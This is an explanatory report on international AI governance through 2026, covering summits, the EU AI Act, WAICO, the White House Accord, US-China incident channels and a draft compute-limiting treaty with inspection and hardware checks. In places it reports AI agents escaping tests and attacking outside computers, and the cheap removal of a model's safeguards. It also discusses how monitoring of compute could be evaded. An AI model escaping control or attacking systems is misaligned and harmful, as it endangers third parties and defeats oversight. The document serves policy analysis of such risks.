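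At the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. allAfrica reports that she wanted this to be "a condition of the sale".

Such a switch would work only on models that run on the supplier's own computers. It would protect a ministry or hospital from a faulty system, but it wouldn't stop an agent on a server in another country from attacking the bank.

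With fewer than 300,000 people, Barbados also has little bargaining power. A group of Caribbean countries would have more, and a bloc as large as the European Union would have much more.

The switch would give small governments power over foreign companies, but it could also give them power over their own citizens. A prime minister facing an election could declare an emergency and cut off the tool that opposition journalists use to search public records. Governments already shut down the internet, and the campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A court could be required to approve any cut-off lasting more than a few days, which would still let the government respond quickly to an attack.

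### Checks on a global body

The main proposals for preventing abuse by a global AI body protect different people:

| Check | Protects governments from one another | Protects people from their own government |
|---|---|---|
| Divided control | Yes, if several countries hold the keys | Only if courts or legislatures hold some too |
| Supermajority votes | Yes | Rarely, and they may shield an abusive government |
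| Open records | Partly | Yes, where people can publish and protest |
| Citizens' assemblies | Very little | Partly, if governments have to respond |
| Rights of exit | Yes, when a state can leave | Yes, when a person can leave and another country will admit her |
| Seats for small states | Yes | No |

To divide control of a model, engineers can encrypt it and split the key into five parts, so that any three parts unlock it. If five governments hold one part each, no two can seize the model or block its use. This would address the main weakness of a monopoly laboratory, which is that its host country could take it over. However, someone could copy the model once it is unlocked and running, and three governments could still agree to use it to spy on their own citizens. Giving one part to a court or an elected parliament would make such spying harder.

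Supermajority rules stop a narrow majority of governments from imposing its will. How well they work depends on whether they count countries, people or both. Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so the smallest two-thirds of members could pass a decision while representing only about 8% of the world's people. The European Union avoids this problem by usually requiring the support of 55% of its countries, representing 65% of its people. But either rule makes it harder to punish a government that mistreats its citizens, since a few allies can help it block a decision.

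Open records help citizens more directly. If a global institution publishes its inspection reports, votes and surveillance rules, journalists and courts can use them to challenge their own governments. Inspectors would have to withhold some details, such as weaknesses in data centres that a thief could exploit, but they could publish those after a fixed delay so that officials couldn't keep embarrassing facts secret forever.

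A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who hear evidence and make recommendations. In 2016 Ireland set up one with 99 citizens and a judge as chair. It recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum in 2018. A French assembly on climate change was less successful. President Macron had promised to pass on its 149 proposals unfiltered, but he dropped or weakened many of them.

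In 2021 organisers convened a global assembly of 100 people, also on climate. A lottery of that size represents individuals rather than countries. A random draw of 100 people from the whole world would have about a 1 in 300 chance of including anyone from Barbados.

Having little say is one reason small countries want guaranteed seats. Guterres said in July that most countries "have had no say" in decisions about AI (AFP, *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future*). In September he said that global institutions still reflect a "largely bygone age" (Cyprus Mail, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026). Seats would give small governments influence that larger ones might try to buy. The economists Kuziemko and Werker found that American aid to a country rises by 59% when it sits on the UN Security Council. A dissident in a small dictatorship would gain nothing if the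 dictator's ambassador filled the seat. The International Labour Organization does better on this point because its worker delegates can vote against their own governments.

Citizens are better protected from those in power when they can leave. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A global AI body could require member states to let their citizens emigrate, but that would help less if every country used the same surveillance system. A state's right to leave the body is more of a trade-off. It protects a country if the body turns oppressive, but it also lets a government take the benefits of membership and then escape inspection, as North Korea tried to do.

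Global rules can help governments control their citizens. In 2020 Turkey's government passed a law that gave it new powers to inspect charities and suspend their staff. It cited the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, the model for Trager's proposed AI body, though the task force had never asked for a crackdown on critics. An AI body that graded countries on how closely they monitored chips and users could encourage the same abuse unless it also marked them down for spying on critics.

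The European Court of Human Rights lets individuals take their own government to an outside judge, which none of the checks in the table does. People who have tried their national courts can complain to it directly, and its judgments bind the government. Governments usually pay the compensation it orders, but they can be slow to change their laws. Russia ignored many judgments before the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, expelled it in 2022.

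A similar court for an AI body could hear a complaint from a journalist who suspected that officials had used the body's monitoring system to find her sources. The governments whose citizens most need such a court are the least likely to accept it, but they might if membership also brought chips or access to models that they couldn't get elsewhere.

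## What governments have set up for AI, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 governments have mostly created AI bodies that write principles, gather evidence or hold meetings. No international AI body can yet inspect a company, monitor citizens or take control of a model. A few rich countries helped create nearly all of these bodies, and most countries had no part in any until recently.

### Principles and a partnership

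In May 2019 the 36 members of the OECD and six other countries adopted the first AI principles agreed by a large group of governments. Under these principles, AI should respect human rights, people should be able to understand and challenge its results, and those who build or run it should be accountable for it. A month later the G20 countries, which include China and Russia, endorsed a version of them. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

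The OECD can compare what its members do and publish the results, but it can't penalise a government that ignores its AI principles. The principles have mainly influenced laws made by others, such as the European Union's AI Act, which defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD.

The Global Partnership on AI began in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU as a reduced version of the expert panel that France and Canada had proposed. Its working groups studied subjects such as data and the future of work. The United States held back at first and joined partly to counter China's influence. The partnership produced reports and small projects but had no authority over any government's policy. It merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024.

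### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed a scientific report on the risks, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test models. The British institute started with about £100 million, more than most international AI bodies have had. However, it tests unreleased models only when companies let it.

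At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to release a model that exceeded it. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. The network lets testers compare methods but has no power to require tests.

The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on investment and public benefit. About 60 countries signed its statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Current AI, a foundation that funds open data and tools that serve the public, started there with $400 million from the French government, charities and companies. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and Britain, endorsed a declaration. It was mostly about spreading AI's benefits, and its commitments were voluntary.

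The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the texts they signed covered catastrophic risk less and less. The early summits produced the most useful results by giving governments a shared account of the evidence and people who can test models.

### Laws from Europe

The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. By September 2025, no signatory had ratified it.

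A government that ratifies the treaty must make sure its own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people harmed by a decision can challenge it. For private companies, each government may apply the treaty's rules directly or choose other measures. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and governments needn't apply it to national security. A conference of the members will discuss how well the treaty is working, but it creates no court or inspectors.

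The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them badly because of it. The fine for a banned use can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The law also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, including American and Chinese developers who had no say in writing it. The EU could pass and enforce such a law because it already had a parliament, a court and a common market, which no other group of countries could quickly copy.

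### The United Nations

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed an advisory body of 39 experts. Its final report, in September 2024, examined seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none. The report recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and a small UN office. The body also considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend one unless the risks became more serious.

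The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They write a yearly report meant to inform policy without recommending any, and their work does not cover military AI.

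The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also writes shorter briefs, including one published the day before the Bridgetown summit in November. In it, according to allAfrica, the panel urged countries to test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Ministries could act on this advice soon, without anyone else's permission.

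Governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. That is a real change from 2024, but the dialogue doesn't negotiate a text, so those countries could share their views but not vote. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the two largest AI powers set out rival approaches there. The American side argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese side presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow inequality between countries.

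### An organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that poorer countries can join. The Chinese premier had proposed it a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

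SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, describes how it will work. A Council of members decides and a Secretariat carries out the decisions. The work falls under three headings:

- building skills and access to AI, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy
- matching countries that need AI systems with those that supply them, and building open-source software together
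- supporting the UN's own work on AI

Any state may join. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC lists 37 members and reports a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their populations add up to about 40% of the world's people, with over two-fifths of those in China.

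No G7 or EU country joined WAICO, as The Business Times points out in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. India didn't join either, although it hosted the February summit and speaks for poorer countries as often as China does. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan are all absent, so WAICO has none of the countries that make the most advanced chips or the machines for printing them.

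WAICO's legal status is a little unclear. *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*, a report in the Italian newspaper La Verità, says that China was the first to ratify the agreement and that there are 38 founding members. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but that may be the date only for Russia. WAICO had already held its first summit, in Beijing. Iran asked there for a department on ethics and for affordable access to computing power and models, and complained about sanctions, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

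WAICO resembles the promotional half of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It offers help with peaceful uses but has no inspectors, and the published accounts of its founding mention no safety condition for receiving help. Its help doesn't deter cheating, because a member that built something dangerous would still receive it. This may be a reasonable deal for a government that has little computing power and can't build a frontier model anyway.

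SESEC asks whether the open membership will produce real pluralism or just the adoption of Chinese standards. If the matching service mostly connects buyers in Africa and Asia with Chinese suppliers, those countries will adopt Chinese technical standards without any vote on them. Their decision to join is understandable, since the alternatives offered them so little. American export policy is also becoming more restrictive. President Trump said in November that the United States wouldn't allow its companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

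### The White House Accord

The American government prefers company promises to treaties. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary and calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to check compliance.

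US officials and companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of the year each company will form a team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then they will also announce a process for keeping models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" for their board committees to meet by the same day.

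The accord is more concrete than most of what the summits produced, and it covers the most important companies. The auditors might well find real problems. But each company picks its own auditor and writes its own standards, and one that fell short would suffer embarrassment at most. Foreign governments have no part in the accord.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed under Trump in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit,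 US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

Trump and Xi approved this at their summit in Washington later that week. They agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. They are almost identical, but the Chinese text uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence", although the White House had said that both sides would use the American term.

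Some people compared the channel to the telegraph link that the White House and the Kremlin set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The Americans and Soviets didn't settle the same question until 1971, when they agreed on a list that included any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and any planned missile launch beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other. An AI list would be harder to write. Beijing should get a call if an American company's agents escape from a test and reach a Chinese bank, but it isn't obvious that it should if they break into another American company, as happened in July.

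Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit, he announced an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump added that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details.

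The military understanding is broader than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is very loose. As Bessent describes it, a person has to be involved in launching a major operation, so a drone could still choose its own targets once the operation had begun. Guterres considers that unacceptable and wants it banned. Neither government has said how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The state-run Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no military agreement.

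The US and China remained rivals throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump's announcement about Xi doesn't necessarily contradict his opposition to "globalist" regulation of AI, since he seems willing to make a deal with the one country whose AI worries him but not to accept rules that a hundred others would help to write.

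### Calls for more

In September 2025 more than 200 well-known people and over 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that no AI system may cross. The signatories included Nobel laureates, AI researchers and former heads of government and state, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. They wanted the agreement to have working enforcement.

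Some leaders of AI companies have moved in the same direction. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman agreed about the pace and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The two harder steps, coordination and international cooperation, depend on other companies and on governments. OpenAI suggested an international inspectorate in 2023, but governments have not started to negotiate one.

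According to President Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI industry leaders have signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept its principles to get market access. The call would have real force if the EU wrote this requirement into law, since companies can otherwise refuse to sign without penalty.

On 23 November 2026, in Bridgetown, the UN and Barbados asked member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures and approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that can't manage these alone. Guterres said that AI models can't be allowed to develop faster than people's ability to control their safety. The request came five weeks before the deadline for the red lines.

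### Dates ahead

G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. Guterres, who has pushed harder for international AI rules than any other official, leaves office at the end of the month. The companies' first promises under the White House Accord fall due on 31 December and the rest a month later. In 2027 Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit, and the second Global Dialogue will take place in New York.

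### Which functions have a body, money or binding force

| Function | What exists | Money | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid or limit harmful uses | EU AI Act, Council of Europe treaty, US-China understanding | National and EU regulators' budgets | EU law binds; the treaty binds only countries that ratify it; the understanding has no published text |
| Set standards | OECD principles, network of safety institutes, White House Accord | Mostly national | None |
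| Develop AI jointly | Current AI; WAICO's planned research | $400 million for Current AI at its launch | None |
| Share the gains | WAICO, UN training network, proposed UN fund | No pledges reported for the UN fund | None that obliges anyone to pay |

More bodies work on standards than on any other function, and another body would add the least there. Several groups can already explain how to test a model, but none can make a developer run the test, except to some extent in the EU.

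The bodies that share AI's gains have attracted the most members since 2025, but they have very little money, far less than the ozone treaty's fund. China could finance WAICO generously, but would then probably decide how WAICO spent the money.

There is almost no joint development of frontier AI. Current AI's $400 million was never meant to fund models that compete with those of the leading companies, and most WAICO members lack the chips to train such models.

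Binding limits on harmful uses of AI exist mainly in the EU, where few of the most capable models are made. The EU can influence the companies that make these models only while they want European customers. It has no influence over models that armies build for themselves, which fall outside the AI Act, the Council of Europe treaty and the UN panel's remit.

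## Whether an AI agreement could be reached, checked and enforced

Outside the European Union, almost no binding rules limit AI, and many people doubt that governments could do much better. They argue that the leading powers are rivals, that no government would let inspectors near its most valuable computers, that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and that countries that broke an agreement would go unpunished. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty against which these objections can be tested. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to everyone's life.

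### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. People could keep using existing AI. The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
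| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, on a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the level at which Belfield would only require companies to report. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1922 naval treaty also set limits below what its members already had, so they had to scrap warships.

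Within 120 days, governments would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022) and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of that speed. The largest cluster that could stay outside the system would therefore reach the level for monitoring in

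10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

The cluster would need about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations, which would deter most people but not a patient organisation. The limit on further training of old models, 10²³ operations, is easier to break because the same cluster would reach it in about 73 days.

A council of the United States and China would govern the treaty, and either country could veto a decision. A technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

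### Would Washington and Beijing accept limits?

The United States and China both have good reasons to refuse an agreement. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China has about 15%, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). An equal limit on training would take away most of the value of that lead. China might see a halt as a way to keep it in second place, since Americans would still have far more chips for running existing models. Neither has much reason to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the two countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

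The best argument for an agreement is that a superintelligence nobody could control would destroy the winner of the race along with the loser. How much this matters to a government depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is and how likely it thinks it is to win. If winning is worth 1, losing −1, a halt 0 and a disaster −10, a government that is 80% sure of winning expects 0.6 from a race without a disaster. It should prefer the halt if it puts the chance of disaster above 0.6 ÷ 10.6, or just under 6%. If it is only 60% sure of winning, the threshold falls to about 2%. If it is 80% sure of winning but thinks a disaster would be only twice as bad as losing, the threshold rises to about 23%.

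Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. In a 2023 survey of researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI eventually outperforms people at every task. A leader could want a halt without thinking disaster likely, but would have to take the risk seriously and believe that their own country's AI would be as dangerous as their rival's. The two governments have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which suggests that they see some shared danger, though not enough to slow down.

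The Soviet Union and the United States signed treaties limiting missiles even though they trusted each other very little. By then each had thousands of warheads and knew what it would gain by adding more. Nobody knows how valuable a superintelligence would be, so it is harder to agree on an equal sacrifice.

### What other countries could do

Trager suggests that middle powers could use their markets to change this calculation. Alphabet and Microsoft each earn about half their revenue outside the United States, so a common rule in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf would be expensive to ignore. These countries also control some of what AI developers need. One Dutch company makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of those chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the memory used with them.

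The threat would be awkward to carry out, because a country that withheld its machines from American chip makers could lose access to American-designed chips, and several of these countries rely on American troops. The G7 exempted American companies from the global minimum tax within months of a threat from Congress. Access to their markets probably gives middle powers enough influence to obtain outside testing of products sold to them. It would give them much less influence over a secret military project, which has no customers to lose.

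Most other governments have a different objection, based on sovereignty. The draft would subject them to limits that two countries set and could change, and would deny AI chips to those that stayed out. Scher and colleagues say the council could grow, but they want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement under which Taiwan, which isn't a party to the NPT, accepts nuclear inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

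The two great powers could inspect each other's sites without free access. Under the missile treaty of 1987, each side could station inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles, but couldn't look around inside the factory. The draft similarly allows sensitive data centres to be monitored with more instruments and fewer foreign visitors. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post on another proposal, suggests that an international institution do the inspecting to reduce suspicion between states. Either method would still reveal the data centres' locations to an enemy, a danger that helped defeat the atomic plans of 1946.

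### What the public wants

Voters seem more willing than their governments to accept limits on AI. Four surveys from late 2024 and 2025 asked about this in different ways. Gallup ran one in the United States, YouGov ran one in Britain, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, commissioned another in the United States. The accountancy firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed many countries.

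| Survey | Sample | What people could support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,128 Americans | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 Americans | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever | 64% |
| YouGov | 2,344 Britons | A ban on developing AI that is smarter than people | 60% |
| KPMG and Melbourne | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | International laws on AI | About 75% |

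The wording of the questions accounts for some of the difference. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow the technology. "Rules" could also mean anything from a data-protection notice to a ban. None of the questions described foreign inspectors in American data centres or mentioned what a halt might do to people's pensions, many of which hold shares in AI companies. In the Gallup survey, about eight in ten also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which means many respondents wanted both caution and an American lead.

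Chinese leaders face less pressure from voters than American leaders do, and their public may be more enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese respondents were internet users, who are richer and more urban than the average Chinese person. Public opinion probably wouldn't prevent a treaty in either country, but few politicians have yet lost an election over AI.

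### What inspectors can see

The bigger a data centre is, the harder it is to hide. The first three columns below are based on Scher and colleagues' estimates of what intelligence services and police could find, and on a rough figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The last column extends their calculation for the 16-chip cluster.

| H100 chips | Power | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
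|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | Quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Needn't be declared | 2 years |

The rows for 100 and 1,000 chips show where the agreement is weakest. A hundred chips use less power than a large supermarket and could exceed the training ban's limit of 10²⁴ operations in four months. Smugglers have already moved far more than 100 chips. Gomes describes an American case from 2025 in which a network had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, which would be about 5,000 chips at the prices Scher and colleagues give. If linked in one place, these chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in just over two days.

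Inspectors would need to track chips from the factory, which is easier than finding them later because so few companies make them. They could also use sales records, customs data and reports from employees. These methods would not cover older chips or any factory that a government hides. Tracking will probably become harder as China develops its own supply chain.

An inspector can't learn what chips are being used for by counting them. The operator of a declared data centre would have to list its computing jobs, and inspectors could rerun a random selection to see whether they got the same results. Suppose a centre with 100,000 chips used 1% of its computing time for a forbidden project. That is equivalent to running 1,000 chips full time, which would reach the banned amount of computing in 12 days. If inspectors reran 300 randomly chosen pieces of work, the chance that at least one came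 from the hidden project would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the operator has declared all its chips and can't predict which pieces the inspectors will choose.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Chips usually need to exchange much more data to train a model together than to answer users' questions. Scher and colleagues propose switching off any hardware that inspectors couldn't check.

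### Checks built into the hardware

Instruments could replace some of the inspectors, which would make a treaty easier to accept. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 such mechanisms and rated how close each is to use. The main ones are:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; rough estimates from power use; software that recognises AI training when customers don't disguise it |
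| Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; software that recognises disguised training; power readings combined with other signals |
| No working prototype | Counters inside chips; mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model; chips that enforce limits themselves |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. The ones available now work best when a company cooperates. For example, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, if 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs were AI training, the software would flag about 95 of them along with 495 other jobs. Power readings can also cause false alarms, because a climate simulation can look like AI training.

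A counter inside the chip would avoid much of this. In one design, the chip receives a licence for a set number of operations, subtracts each one it performs, and stops at zero. Thousands of small security circuits would check the licence, so disabling one wouldn't unlock the whole chip. They would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts all the checks in a single processor inside a sealed case, which is easier to protect, but an attacker would need to defeat only that processor. Nvidia's chips already count their operations, but their control software gives access to the counters, so a government could probably falsify the counts.

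Ansari thinks hardware should reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than make it impossible. He cites estimates that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Scher and colleagues think engineers might add controls to existing chips within one or two years if governments already know where the chips are. They would rely on inspectors until then. A first agreement covering the largest data centres could probably be verified without new chips, but a ban that reaches down to 16 chips probably could not.

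### Better algorithms and open models

Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a model that takes two years to train on an undeclared cluster today could be trained on the same chips in 81 days two years from now, and in nine days four years from now. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer design behind today's chatbots reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

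This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If the research restrictions halved the pace on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 1.7 a year, the four-year figure would be 81 days instead of nine. But satellites cannot detect ideas, so Scher and colleagues would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training uses only methods on an official list. They think it helps that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A government would still find it hard to detect a few of them working in secret, and bans on publishing would face serious legal challenges in the United States, whose constitution protects free speech. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce.

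The draft also leaves a gap for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall the copies, so the draft only limits how much people may train them further. That limit doesn't prevent some cheap, dangerous changes. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They adapted the model through OpenAI's own service, so keeping weights secret wouldn't have been enough to prevent this.

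Gomes concludes that restricting open models may push users toward smuggled chips and less visible suppliers, and would leave poorer countries dependent on foreign companies. He prefers to allow open models and put checks in the hardware. His evidence that users would switch in this way is mostly indirect. The hardware checks don't exist yet, and older home computers wouldn't have them. But he is right that a training limit does little about the models people already have. Such a limit is better suited to stopping a future superintelligence than to preventing misuse today.

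Even for that purpose, the draft assumes that ability comes mainly from training. Some recent models get better results by doing more calculation when they answer a question. If that continues, inspectors would also have to limit how people run models, which would be much more intrusive.

### Diplomacy and the pace of AI

The time that past treaties took looks discouraging next to a threefold yearly fall. The periods below run from the start of formal talks until the treaty took effect:

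| Agreement | Time | Fall in the operations needed over the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | 3 months, 1986 | 1.3 times |
| Montreal Protocol | 2 years, 1986–1989 | 9 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 years, 1965–1970 | About 240 times |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | 12 years, 1982–1994 | Over 500,000 times |

The trend surely won't hold for 12 years, but even five years of it would make any limit diplomats set at the start useless. A treaty can let a technical body change the limits, as the Montreal Protocol does through its adjustments. But under the draft, either great power could let a tighter limit lapse after 30 days.

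The fastest agreement in the table, the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents, built on guidelines the IAEA had published in 1985. Governments had shown little interest in making the guidelines binding, but after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, they agreed on a convention by September. In 1963 the Americans, Soviets and British negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks, but they had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and had been through the Cuban missile crisis nine months earlier. They reached agreement partly by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect.

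Governments could write an AI agreement now and specify what would bring it into force. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty of roughly this kind. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger loses little by signing, since it expects no pause.

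Such a government may also deny that the trigger has occurred. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, despite strong suspicions, and ordering a halt to a national industry would be harder. One solution is to make the pause automatic unless members vote to lift it, just as old UN sanctions on Iran returned unless the Security Council voted otherwise. The trigger would also have to be something outsiders can observe, such as a model passing an agreed test or an AI agent attacking computers outside its developer's control. OpenAI's agents attacked such computers in July 2026, and no government has limited training in response.

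Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a trigger, which might come too late because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control everyone who could run a copy. But without a shock, few governments will accept the stricter plan they propose, so a prepared text may be the most that can be ready when a shock comes. Scher and colleagues accept something similar, proposing stages that begin with modest measures to build confidence.

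### Do treaties work without penalties?

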